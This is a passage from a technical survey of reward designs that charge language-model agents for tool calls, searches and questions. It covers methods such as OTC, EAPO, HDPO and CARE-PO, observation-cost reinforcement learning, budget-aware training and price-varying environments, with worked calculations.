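| OTC with warm start | 59.81% (1.00) | 55.42% (1.14) | 45.99% (1.60) |
| OTC-Strict with warm start | 56.37% (0.64) | 53.32% (1.10) | 46.23% (1.64) |
| OTC-Strict without warm start | 52.35% (0.49) | 26.97% (0.00) | 10.41% (0.00) |

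On HotPotQA, the warm start mattered more than the form of the penalty. It raised OTC's accuracy by more than ten points and added only a third of a search per question. Without the warm start, the model hardly ever searched twice, although many of these questions need two facts. The strict version with a warm start answered 29% of the questions from memory, searched once for 35% and searched at least twice for 36%. On Natural Questions, the harsher penalty mattered more. The strict version answered 36% of the questions from memory, and its accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than plain OTC's.

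The model also learned fairly well which questions to search for. On Natural Questions, the strict version tried to search for 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong, but only 19% of those the original model always got right. Plain OTC searched for every question in both groups.

The weakness of the strict rule is that a lucky guess counts as proof that searching was unnecessary. If the model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer and eight rollouts in a group don't search, there is a 34% chance that at least one of those eight is right. Every rollout that searched then gets no reward. Gul and colleagues left out an extreme case, the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, because the answers are so often "no" that a model could gain reward by guessing.

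Another experiment replaced the search engine with a perfect helper that returned the correct answer. Within 50 training steps, every model learned to ask for help on every question, even under the strict rule. The best policy was still to answer from memory the questions whose answers the model knew, but always asking earned a high reward from the start, and the models never explored enough to find a better policy.

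### EAPO: adjustment for difficulty

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, point out that a model rarely attempts a task without tools if tools are available. Training then has little evidence of whether the model needed them. Their method, EAPO, makes 16 attempts at each task and forbids tools in at least two of them. It also reduces the penalty on tasks the model finds hard. If a fraction s of the 16 attempts succeed, the difficulty is D = 1 − s, and a rollout with m calls earns

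R = [D + (1 − D) · e^(−β(m − n))] × (original reward),

where n is again the smallest number of calls in a correct rollout and β is 1 in the main experiments. Two calls more than the minimum cost a correct rollout 76% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, but only 11% if two succeeded.

Under this formula, extra calls raise a negative reward. EAPO gives a badly formatted rollout −1 before the discount, so extra calls bring its reward closer to zero. A designer can avoid this by keeping rewards from going below zero or by discounting only positive rewards.

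On four sets of multi-step factual questions, a 7B model trained with EAPO made 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 when trained with GRPO and no penalty for calls. Its average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was also higher, at 51.6 versus 46.8. EAPO also changes how much weight training gives to individual words, but its difficulty-adjusted penalty did affect the number of calls. Removing the penalty raised calls on HotPotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered F1 by about three points.

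On mathematics, the same model did not learn to skip unnecessary tool calls. It still made 1.01 calls per grade-school problem, though the original model solved 90.2% of them without tools and EAPO's version solved 92.0% with them. This is possibly because the tool-free attempts used a prompt that prohibited tools. The model may have learned to obey the prohibition without learning to skip tools when they were allowed.

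*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports a very different result from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fang and Sun penalized calls only in correct rollouts, and only on tasks that the model solved more than 20% of the time. Calls on the grade-school problems fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

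### The charge inside a group comparison

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can distort a per-query penalty. In the earlier group of four coding rollouts, A was correct after one test, B was correct after six, and C and D were wrong. If the reward function subtracts 0.01 for each test in a correct rollout, the rewards are 0.99, 0.94, 0 and 0. The advantages of A and B are then 1.05 and 0.95, so B's five extra tests make little difference.

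Now suppose that C and D had also been correct, after zero and two tests. The rewards are 0.99, 0.94, 1 and 0.98. Their standard deviation is only 0.023, so B's advantage becomes −1.65. The five extra tests now make about 21 times as much difference to the advantage. Raising the charge tenfold would not change these advantages, because the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation would both grow tenfold.

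Fang and Sun call this "sign reversal", because a correct rollout receives a negative advantage. The problem is the size of the advantage; its sign seems reasonable, since B wasted five tests on a task that the model always solves. In their experiment with an ordinary combined reward, training broke down near step 1,100. To remedy this, they calculate separate advantages for accuracy and economy and limit the second to slightly less than the first, plus a small constant. A 1.5B model trained this way got 33.3% on AIME 2024 and 26.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 30.0% and 20.0% for the combined reward. Each difference is only one or two problems, so avoiding the breakdown is better evidence for the remedy than the scores are.

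### HDPO: separate signals for accuracy and economy

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, object to combined rewards for nearly the opposite reason. If α is the weight on economy, the combined advantage is

A = (accuracy reward − its mean) / (standard deviation of accuracy) + a term proportional to α

when α is small. They conclude that a mild penalty has almost no effect and a strong one suppresses calls the model needs. This is true of groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When every answer is right, the standard deviation of accuracy is zero and even a tiny penalty decides everything, as the coding example shows. Zeng and colleagues' small charge did remove most of their model's calls, so a combined reward can work.

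HDPO, the method in *Act Wisely*, gives each correct rollout with T calls an economy score of 1/(T + 1). It compares this score only with those of other correct rollouts, and it leaves economy out entirely if fewer than two rollouts were correct. The training loss is

L = L(accuracy advantage) + 0.15 × L(economy advantage).

In the original coding group, A and B each have an accuracy advantage of +1, while A's economy advantage is +1 and B's is −1. The weighted sums are 1.15 for A, 0.85 for B and −1 for each of the two wrong rollouts. In the group where every rollout is correct, B gets −0.17 instead of −1.65. HDPO can therefore still discourage a correct rollout, but only slightly.

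Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an 8B model that answers questions about images and can run code or search. They report that Metis called tools in 2% of cases, compared with 98% after training without a charge. They also tried different weights on economy:

| Weight on economy | V* Bench | HRBench-8K | CharXiv reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no charge) | 88.7% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
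| 0.10 | 88.0% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

Accuracy was highest on all four benchmarks with the charge set at 0.15. At 0.20 it was lower, though still slightly above the uncharged model on three of them. The exact optimum is uncertain because the gains are small and the V* Bench scores fall, rise and fall again. It is safer to conclude that the model could drop nearly all its tool calls without losing accuracy. These benchmarks therefore contain few questions that require a tool, which makes them a weak test of whether Metis would use one when necessary.

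### CARE-PO: a budget fixed before training

OTC, MASH and EAPO all measure waste against the model's own shortest correct rollout. Because this standard moves as the model changes, *CARE-PO* instead gives each task a reference budget B before training starts. A language model reduces a known successful rollout to its essential steps and lists the evidence they produce. The number of steps becomes the budget after a second prompt checks that it is achievable. The training set has 300 tasks with budgets of three to five calls.

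The cost of a rollout, measured in budgets, is

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − E),

where E is the share of the listed evidence that the rollout found. An exact repeat of an earlier call therefore counts twice, and missing half the evidence costs as much as half a budget. The reward is

R = V × [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))],

where V is 1 for a correct answer and b·E for a wrong one, with b at most 0.30. The constant γ sets how steeply the reward falls with cost.

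With γ = 1 and a budget of four calls, a correct rollout that finds all the evidence earns 1.23 if it uses two calls, 1 if it uses four and 0.62 if it uses eight. If four of those eight calls are exact repeats, it earns 0.52. A correct guess without any calls earns 1, the same as the four-call rollout, because it found none of the evidence. A wrong answer earns at most 0.45 and a correct one at least 0.5, however many calls each uses. Unlike a purely multiplicative reward, this one still rewards a failing rollout for making fewer calls, provided it has found some evidence.

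During training, some prompts carry a tag that asks for low effort and others a tag that asks for high effort, and a call costs more under the low tag. One model thus learns two levels of thrift. The table shows success on the 165 GAIA tasks, with calls per task in brackets:

| | Untrained | OTC | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
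| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

Just stating a budget in the prompt did not help. With this prompt, the untrained 9B model made 8.5 calls per task, and its success rate fell to 35.4%.

The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same 300 tasks without a charge, so some of the improvement in success could come from the additional training. Failed attempts that reached the limit of 20 calls accounted for 58.5% of the calls that the 9B model saved at low effort, and they fell from 15.6% to 1.4% of all attempts. The model also made 57.5% fewer calls on the 37 tasks that it solved in every run both before and after training.

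The savings carried over less well to simpler questions, which leave fewer calls to cut. At low effort, the 9B model made 23% as many calls as before on four sets of multi-step factual questions, and its accuracy fell on all four, including from 75.8% to 63.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 4B and 27B models, which cut their calls less, showed no significant loss of accuracy.

### Collapse to no calls

Penalizing each call can lead a model to stop making them, even on tasks it can't do without them. Some of its guesses are right, and under OTC each correct guess lowers the standard for that question to zero calls. Correct rollouts that used a tool then earn less than the guess, so training makes guessing more common. Eventually nearly all rollouts in a group make no calls. The group then contains no example of a call that helped, and if every guess is wrong, all the advantages are zero. The model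 can relearn to use tools only if it happens to try one by chance.

*CARE-PO* reports this in its own implementation of OTC. After step 300 of training, the 27B model made 0.01 calls per rollout. At that rate, at least 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no call. In a longer, 1,000-step run, the model again stopped calling tools, and its training success rate also fell. The OTC result for the 27B model in the table above comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

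The 4B and 9B models did not collapse under OTC, but this doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable. The 27B runs used a learning rate about two thirds higher than the others, which may have contributed to the collapse. Small models can collapse too, as Gul and colleagues' 3B model did under the strict penalty without a warm start.

CARE-PO has two defences. First, a rollout without calls finds no evidence, so it earns nothing if it is wrong and at most 1 if it is right. Second, CARE-PO adds the known successful rollout to each group of eight as a ninth member. If the model guesses wrongly in all eight of its own rollouts, they all earn 0 and would have zero advantage without the ninth. With it, each wrong guess gets an advantage of −0.35 and the successful rollout gets +2.83, so training pushes the model back towards using tools. When the model is doing well, the added rollout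 usually scores below average because it is long. CARE-PO then sets its negative advantage to zero so that training doesn't make that rollout less likely.

With these defences, the 27B model levelled off at about three calls per rollout, and fewer than 1% of its rollouts made no calls. The second defence requires a successful rollout for every training task. MASH's warm start needs only 1,000 examples for a whole dataset, and they don't have to be correct. However, the warm start provides no further protection once reinforcement learning begins.

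### Why counting calls misprices them

Most of these reward functions apply the same penalty to any two calls made at the same point in a rollout. A medical agent penalized per call would choose one MRI over three blood tests, although the MRI costs far more. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided this by basing each test's penalty on its listed price. An agent can also reduce its number of calls by putting several operations into one Python program, which may not reduce the computation used.

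The formulas can also give larger penalties to calls that use less compute. HDPO's economy score falls by 0.5 for the first call and by less than 0.01 for the tenth, but the tenth call tends to take more compute in use because the model has to process a longer context.

Calls also differ in how much they help. When *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* asked Qwen3-14B to reason about whether it needed a tool, the model lost 34.7 percentage points of accuracy on hard tasks for each call it saved. A fixed penalty per call would penalize those calls as much as the ones the model could safely skip on easy tasks.

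Some of the kinds of waste that *CARE-PO* distinguishes are also more harmful than others. Agents answered wrongly in 42.2% of runs with calls that returned nothing new, 68.1% of runs with repeated calls, and 73.7% of runs in which they ignored a useful clue. The double penalty for repeated calls and the penalty for missing evidence reflect this. Even so, a language model labelled as necessary 21% of the calls that the 9B model dropped at low effort.

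The number of calls was a reasonable guide to how much text the model used, though. At low effort, the 9B model made 59% fewer calls on GAIA, wrote 45% fewer tokens and processed 67% less context. A simple count may therefore be good enough when all the calls are web searches or short programs, but it is misleading when one call can cost a thousand times as much as another.

### The case for leaving queries free at first

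Chen and colleagues argue against strong penalties early in training because they can teach a model to avoid a tool before it has learned to use it well. Suppose a model initially solves 40% of problems unaided and 42% with a tool. Without a penalty, training favours the tool from the start. If using the tool reduces the reward for a correct answer by 10%, the expected reward with the tool falls to about 0.38, below the 0.40 for working unaided. Training then favours working without the tool, and the model never gets the practice that would make the tool more useful.

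Gul and colleagues' results fit this account. Under the strict penalty, the model that began without a warm start stopped searching on HotPotQA and ended at 27% accuracy, half of what it reached when it was first shown examples of searching. Zeng and colleagues' model, which trained with no penalty on calls at first, kept nearly all its accuracy after the penalty was added.

Some newer rewards train the model to be correct before they train it to be efficient. EAPO's penalty starts out weak because the model fails most tasks at first, so they all count as difficult. For roughly the first 25 steps, models trained with different values of β performed about the same. HDPO ignores efficiency until at least two rollouts in a group are correct. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a curriculum that moves from correctness to efficiency.

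Charging from the beginning also has advantages. A model with free tools may never learn to do what the tools do for it. When Fang and Sun disabled the Python interpreter, their model scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained with free calls. Charging early also shortens training. Wang and colleagues found that OTC's runs took less time than Search-R1's because the model made fewer searches and wrote shorter responses. A model can also learn the basic skill from examples, as MASH's did, without a long period of free practice.

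The evidence supports making sure a model can use its tools before charging for calls, but it doesn't show how long calls should stay free. None of these studies compared training a model with a charge from the first step to training the same model with the same charge added later.

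## Training environments in which prices vary

Most of the reward functions above keep the price of information fixed throughout a training run, although CARE-PO uses effort tags to teach two levels of thrift. In use, the price of the same query varies. For example, a ten-minute delay for a test run matters little overnight but a lot while customers wait for a repair. An agent trained at a single price may behave well at that price but not adjust when it changes. To learn to adjust, it has to train at many prices and know the current one each time.

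### Observation as an action with a price

In standard reinforcement learning, the agent sees the state of its world after every step at no cost. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) makes observing the state optional. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to measure the result, and it tries to maximize its rewards minus its measurement costs. In one test world, reaching the goal earns 1 and each measurement costs 0.05.

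Nam, Fleming and Brunskill (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, studied the same problem with hospital tests in mind. Their model, the action-contingent noiselessly observable Markov decision process (ACNO-MDP), consists of:

- a set of states, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a);
- a choice m, which is 1 if the agent observes the next state exactly and 0 if it learns nothing;
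- a price C(m), which is c when m = 1 and 0 otherwise;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards worth less.

The agent maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ(R(s_t, a_t) − C(m_t)). Between observations it has only a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. After action a, the belief becomes b′(s′) = Σ_s b(s)P(s′ | s, a). After an observation, the belief assigns probability 1 to the observed state.

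Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, calculate when an observation is worth its price. Let Q(s, a) be the total the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and let a_b be the action that looks best on the belief alone. The measuring value is

MV = −c + γ Σ_s b′(s) [max_a Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_b)],

which is the value of information, discounted by one step, minus the price. In their example, the next state is one of two, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each state has its own correct action, which earns 1. Acting on the belief earns 0.8 on average, and observing first earns 1 − c, so the agent should observe if c is at most 0.2.

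Krale and colleagues also found that the algorithm of Bellinger and colleagues ends up never measuring. The algorithm keeps two scores for each action, one with a measurement and one without. After every step it updates both with the same reward and the same next state, but subtracts the price c from the score with a measurement. That score therefore always ends up lower by c, whether c is 0.01 or 0.5, because neither score reflects the better decisions that a measurement makes possible. This harms the agent in a random environment, though not in one it can predict perfectly.

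Other algorithms don't have this flaw. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) describes neural networks trained on control tasks such as balancing a pole, with measurement prices from 0 to 0.3. It reports that when measuring had a price, an agent learned to measure only when it needed to.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, charge the agent for a different kind of observation, its own rewards. The agent earns every reward but sees it only if it pays, as in a clinical trial where an expensive test reveals whether a treatment worked. One-step lookahead stops too early here as well, because a single extra observation rarely changes which treatment looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row would change the ranking, and compare the price of the whole series with the expected loss from committing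 now. They also point out that some observations are never worth buying. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning that position's value cannot affect any choice.

A question-answering language model is more like the programs used in active feature acquisition, which *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) reviews. Such a program acquires facts about a case one at a time, each at its own price, and then classifies the case. Its queries don't change the case. If the training data contain every fact about every case, the environment can answer any query. The hospital records used to train LA-CDM were not complete enough for this.

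### Calibrate-Then-Act

Ding and colleagues extended environments with varying prices to language models. In each of their three tasks, a query multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor below 1, and the prompt includes the factor.

| Task | Queries | How the factors vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pandora's box | check one of three boxes for the prize | from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Obscure factual questions | one search | between 0.1 and 0.65 |
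| Reading a data file | test one of three formatting points, or run the code | between 0.5 and 1 for a test; that number to the power 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 for a run |

On Pandora's box, stating the probabilities raised optimal play from 23% to 94% and the average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, without any training. A perfect player would have earned 0.649. The probabilities helped only when the model could reason before acting. With reasoning switched off, it played optimally in 20% of cases even when given the probabilities.

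Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the file task. They trained the agent on 1,400 tasks, each at all four price ratios. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. The agent ran fewer tests (2.13 per task instead of 2.67) and gave more correct answers. But it always tested at least one formatting point before running any code, even when a run cost less than a test.

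A rough calculation shows when this is a mistake. Suppose a test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The most likely value of each formatting point is right about 67% of the time, so a guess at all three is right about 30% of the time. The table compares testing all three points before running the code with running it on a guess and testing only if that fails:

| Power | Factor for a run | Test first | Guess first |
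|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Guessing first is clearly better when a run is cheap, and testing first is better when a run is expensive.

Ding and colleagues then trained a second agent whose prompt also gave the probability of each format, which a small separate network estimated from the file's name. This agent did adapt to the prices, but its average reward was only 0.268, compared with 0.259. The gain was statistically significant at the two ratios where running code had the lowest price and absent at the other two. The agent had mainly learned which of two fixed rules suited the price, testing everything first or running code first on the most likely format, and it never significantly beat both.

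### Why a price in the reward is not enough

An agent that can't see the price of a query can only adapt to the average price. Suppose a query raises the chance of success by 0.2 and costs 0.02 in half of the tasks and 0.30 in the other half. Always querying earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 more than never querying, so training without visible prices favours always querying. An agent that sees the price and queries only when it is low earns 0.09 more than one that never queries.

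The file-reading agent could see its prices, so something else must have held it back, and Ding and colleagues blame the lack of stated probabilities. The right choice depends on both the price and the chance that a guess is correct, and the agent would have had to estimate that chance from thousands of file names while learning to act on it. Judging its own knowledge is no easier for a model. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.62 on average, and a simple statistical correction reduced the gap to 0.03.

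A lack of exploration may also explain the result. Before training, the model already tested first in every case. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout, and if a model guesses first in one attempt out of 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain such an attempt. The agent that received probabilities already varied its behaviour before training, so its groups contained both choices. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this variation from the effect of the probabilities themselves. Starting both agents from a mix of examples that test first and examples that guess first would separate the two, much as MASH's warm start mixes examples with different numbers of searches.

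The agent may also have little incentive to adapt to the price. If using one fixed strategy earns nearly as much reward as choosing the best strategy for each price, random variation between rollouts can hide the difference.

### Charges and budgets

A developer can limit spending with a charge for each query or with a budget. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2019), in *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem*, set out the alternatives for a program that spends z on facts about a case and suffers a loss ℓ if it classifies the case wrongly:

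- with a charge, minimize E[ℓ + λz], where λ converts spending into loss;
- with an average budget b, minimize E[ℓ] while keeping E[z] at or below b;
- with a hard budget b, minimize E[ℓ] while keeping z at or below b in every case.

When the budget b limits average spending, the algorithm puts a price λ on spending during training. It raises λ when average spending exceeds b and lowers it when spending falls short, until the program spends about b on average. This suits a developer who knows the monthly budget but not what a correct answer is worth. With a hard budget, the reward doesn't depend on spending, and the environment removes any query that would exceed the remaining budget. Janisch and colleagues give the example of a service that must decide within a fixed time whether a file is malicious.

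Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, prove that a charge does at least as well as a hard budget with the same average spending. Suppose half of all tasks need one query and half need five. A hard budget of three queries per task leaves the difficult half unsolved, and an agent has no reason to save the two spare queries on the easy half. With a suitable charge, the agent makes one query on easy tasks and five on difficult ones, solving them all with the same average of three. Under a hard budget alone, stopping early can never reduce the expected loss, so Aronsson and Chehreghani don't give their agent that option.

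Comparisons between methods that use charges and methods that use hard budgets can be misleading, because a method may look better only because it could spend more on difficult cases. Aronsson and Chehreghani credit *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and Rezvan, 2025), a shared benchmark for feature acquisition, with the observation that researchers often make such comparisons.

### Agents trained across many budgets

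Two projects from autumn 2026 trained language models on budgets that changed from task to task. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to carry out requests by writing Python. Each attempt had a randomly drawn budget of tokens, tool calls or steps, and the prompt stated the total and the amount left at every turn. A control agent was given the same budgets, but its reward depended only on success.

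Agents that lost reward for overspending succeeded within budget substantially more often than the control agent. They also adapted to budgets that were not used in training. Telling an agent its budget therefore works better when the agent is also penalized for overspending, though even this combination can fail, as the file-reading experiment shows.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven reward functions, which affect how an agent handles a task that is going badly. One of them, Gate, gives a reward of 1 for success within the budget and 0 for everything else, so a failing agent loses nothing by spending more. Gate-Neg discourages this by giving −1 for any overspending, but this means that a success over budget scores lower than a failure within budget. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within their budgets most reliably, while a penalty that grows smoothly with the overspend most often gave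 the highest success within a given budget.

A third reward, Dual, penalizes the agent for the size of its overspend and adds a second penalty that rises when the agent often exceeds that particular budget. It learns a separate price for every budget because an agent with one overall target could overspend on tight budgets and make up for it by underspending on generous ones. Averaged across budgets, Dual came closest to the best method at each one.

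Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, trained search agents on budgets of one to five searches. Their method, AnySearch, first shows the agent a running count of the searches left and gradually tightens the budget. In a second phase, the agent sees only the total and has to keep count itself, and training concentrates on the budgets where it does worst. A correct answer earns a bonus based on the unused share of the budget, (B − used) / B, where B is the total number of searches allowed. Each search lowers that share by one fifth when B is 5 and from one to zero when B is 1, so a search takes away more of the bonus when the budget is smaller. The bonus is also smaller on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

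With a budget of five, a 7B model trained this way answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven datasets, compared with 40.3% for the best rival that also used reinforcement learning. A method that only prompts the model about its budget scored 22.7%, but that model had no training in search, so the budget can't explain the whole gap. A more informative test removed the bonus from a 4B model's reward. This lowered its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 37.5% to 34.8%, and the reported figures imply that searches rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 per question. The 7B model's accuracy on Bamboogle still rose slightly, from about 40% to 42%, when it was allowed eight searches, more than in training.

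Both projects count units of a single resource. An agent that has learned to spread ten tool calls over a task may not have learned to choose between a cheap call and an expensive one.

### Stopping rules outside the model

A separate program can also decide when to stop, which leaves the language model as it is. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, take a list of tools that another system has ranked by relevance and choose how far down the list an agent should go. Let V_t be the expected value of having the first t tools and c the price of the next one. Comparing only one more tool with stopping, the program should continue if

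(V_{t+1} − V_t) / c ≥ λ,

where λ is the value of one unit of cost. Relevance alone can't settle this when prices differ. If one tool is worth 0.6 and costs 6, while another is worth 0.3 and costs 1, their values per unit of cost are 0.1 and 0.3. At λ = 0.2, only the less valuable tool is worth its price.

Considering only the next tool fails when a task needs two tools together, because the first adds nothing alone. Feng and colleagues therefore train their stopping rule on the gap between stopping now and stopping at the best later point, and give more weight to decisions where that gap is large. In simulated customer-service tasks, the rule gave an agent 4.4 tools on average instead of 7, with about the same success. The rule selects the tools before any of them runs, so the selection can't depend on what they return.

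Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, control how an agent uses its budget while it works. Their program explores several lines of research at once, and the language model scores each one. The program picks the next line to extend with a probability proportional to V^(1/r), where V is the line's score and r is the share of the budget that remains. Two lines with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have a 67% and 33% chance of being picked at the start, and a 94% and 6% chance when a quarter of the budget is left. On multi-step questions, this method with a small budget beat running attempts in parallel with four times the resources.

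### A worked specification

The following invented environment trains a coding agent to decide whether to release a change to a live service or hold it back. As in the earlier fault example, releasing a faulty change loses 10 and holding back a sound one loses 2.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 0.5% to 60%; the agent can estimate it from the change and the history of the files |
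| Queries | a quick test, the full test suite, a question to a colleague, each with its own error rate |
| Prices | drawn separately for each query, from 0.01 to 2, on a logarithmic scale |
| Display | the prompt states every price, sometimes in money and sometimes in minutes |
| Charge | the reward subtracts the price of every query, whether or not the decision is right |
| Budget | one task in five adds a hard limit |
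| Repeated tests | a rerun copies the earlier result 80% of the time |
| Failed tests | each one triggers a review that costs 3 |
| Disasters | in one task in twenty, releasing a faulty change loses 1,000 |
| Linked queries | in some tasks, a cheap query reveals only which expensive query is useful |

Prices can come from bills and time records, converted into units of reward. If a faulty release costs the company $500 and the agent loses 10 units for it, one unit is worth $50, and a test that uses $5 of computing and waiting has a price of 0.1. Prices should vary widely enough to change the best decision. In the fault example, with a 90% reliable test and a 20% chance of a fault, the best policy runs 3.7 tests on average at a price of 0.01 and none at 1.3. If prices ranged only from 0.01 to 0.02, the agent would have almost nothing to learn about responding to them. Drawing each price independently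 of the test's reliability prevents the agent from using a high price as a sign of a good test.

All rollouts in a GRPO group need the same prices. If the price per test were 0.01 in one rollout and 0.5 in another, two otherwise identical rollouts that each ran two tests would differ in reward by 0.98, and training would favour the one with the lower price. Each group also needs some rollouts that skip queries, which EAPO ensures by forbidding tools in a few of them.

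Simulated tests often make independent errors, unlike real tests, which tend to repeat the same mistake. After one negative result, a second independent test just before the decision is worth 0.049. If the second test copies the first result 80% of the time, it is worth about 0.01. At a price of 0.02, an agent trained with independent errors would still run that test, even though the price is higher than its value.

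False alarms can turn a test's apparent gain into a loss. In the fault example, when the chance of a fault is 5%, a test priced at 0.1 is worth 0.26, so it gains 0.16 before any follow-up. Of these tests, 14% come back positive. If each positive result leads to a compulsory review that costs 3 and finds nothing new, the reviews add an average of 0.42 to the price of each test, and the test loses 0.26 overall. When the chance of a fault is 20%, the same test still gains 0.36 after the reviews. Care cascades in medicine suggest that the environment has to continue after the test and charge for the review. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats delayed harm from measurements as a separate learning problem.

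Ordinary training could teach an agent to skip a test that is worth running because it guards against a rare disaster. Suppose the chance of a fault is 0.5% and a faulty release loses 1,000. Releasing without a test loses 5 on average, holding the change back loses 1.99, and following a test loses 0.70, so the test saves 1.29 compared with the best option without it. But 199 of 200 such tasks have no fault, and in those the rollouts that skipped the test score best. In the remaining task, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages don't reflect the size of the loss. A group in which one rollout loses 1,000 and the others lose nothing has the same advantages as one in which that rollout loses 10.

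The simulator can avoid this because it knows the true probabilities. It can penalize every untested release by its expected loss of 5, rather than only when a rare fault occurs, so the agent's reward reflects the risk in every such task.

Aronsson and Chehreghani describe a fact that provides no information about the answer but identifies which other fact does. An agent that looks only one step ahead never acquires the first fact. An environment without tasks that include such facts can reward agents for looking only one step ahead.

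Varied budgets have worked in experiments, but the settings for repeated tests, reviews and disasters rest on these calculations.

### When the training prices are wrong

The fault example also shows how much the expected loss rises when an agent is trained at the wrong price. Each row of the table gives the best policy for one training price, and the columns show that policy's expected total loss, including what it spends on tests, at three true prices. The policy of never testing has an expected loss of 1.60 at every price.

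| Training price | Average number of tests | True price 0.01 | True price 0.1 | True price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

When the true price of a test is 0.5, an agent trained at a price of 0.01 does worse than one that never tests. A fivefold error in the price is less serious. Setting the training price too low is the worse mistake here, but setting it too high is worse when a missed fault is disastrous, because the agent skips the test that would have caught the fault.

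If the agent has learned to respond to stated prices, the developer can correct a wrong price by changing the prompt, whereas an agent trained at one fixed price has to be retrained. Stating prices doesn't help with costs the developer has left out. An agent that pays for searches but not for questions to its user has an incentive to replace searches with questions, and it will do so more consistently the more accurately it responds to prices.

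Wrong probabilities can do as much damage as wrong prices. Ding and colleagues gave their file-reading agent deliberately worse estimates of the format. Its average reward was 0.251 both when every option had equal probability and when the estimates were right 52% of the time, compared with 0.259 for an agent that received no probabilities. When the estimates were confident but wrong, the reward fell to 0.203. Supplying probabilities therefore helps only if they are good, and uninformative estimates do less harm than confident wrong ones.

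*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues against training agents to handle budgets, because tools and prices change and frequent retraining is too expensive. Its method, INTENT, instead uses a learned model of the tools to simulate what they might return and estimates future costs before each call. Results from Lamb and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues weaken this argument for changes in budget size, since their agents handled budgets that did not appear in their training. The argument is stronger for a new tool whose reliability the agent has not had a chance to learn.

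## Costs that fall on people and outside systems

An agent's operator doesn't pay for everything the agent uses. Answering the agent's questions takes the user's time and attention, and searching a public website uses a server that somebody else pays for. A developer who takes query prices from bills will miss both.

### When a question is worth the interruption

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-information rule to questions that an agent might ask its user. The agent decides whether to ask based on how ambiguous the request is, how large the loss from a wrong action would be and how much effort the question demands. The usual alternative, asking until the agent's confidence passes a fixed threshold, ignores the last two factors.

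Their method needs no training. At each turn, the language model works through five steps:

1. It gives each possible intention θ of the user a probability b(θ).
2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility now, V(b) = max_a Σ b(θ)U(θ, a).
3. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers and predicts how a user with each intention would reply.
4. For each possible answer, it estimates the probabilities again and finds the best action. The average utility over the answers, minus V(b), is the value of the question.
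5. It subtracts a price c and asks the question with the highest net value, or commits if no question has a positive one.

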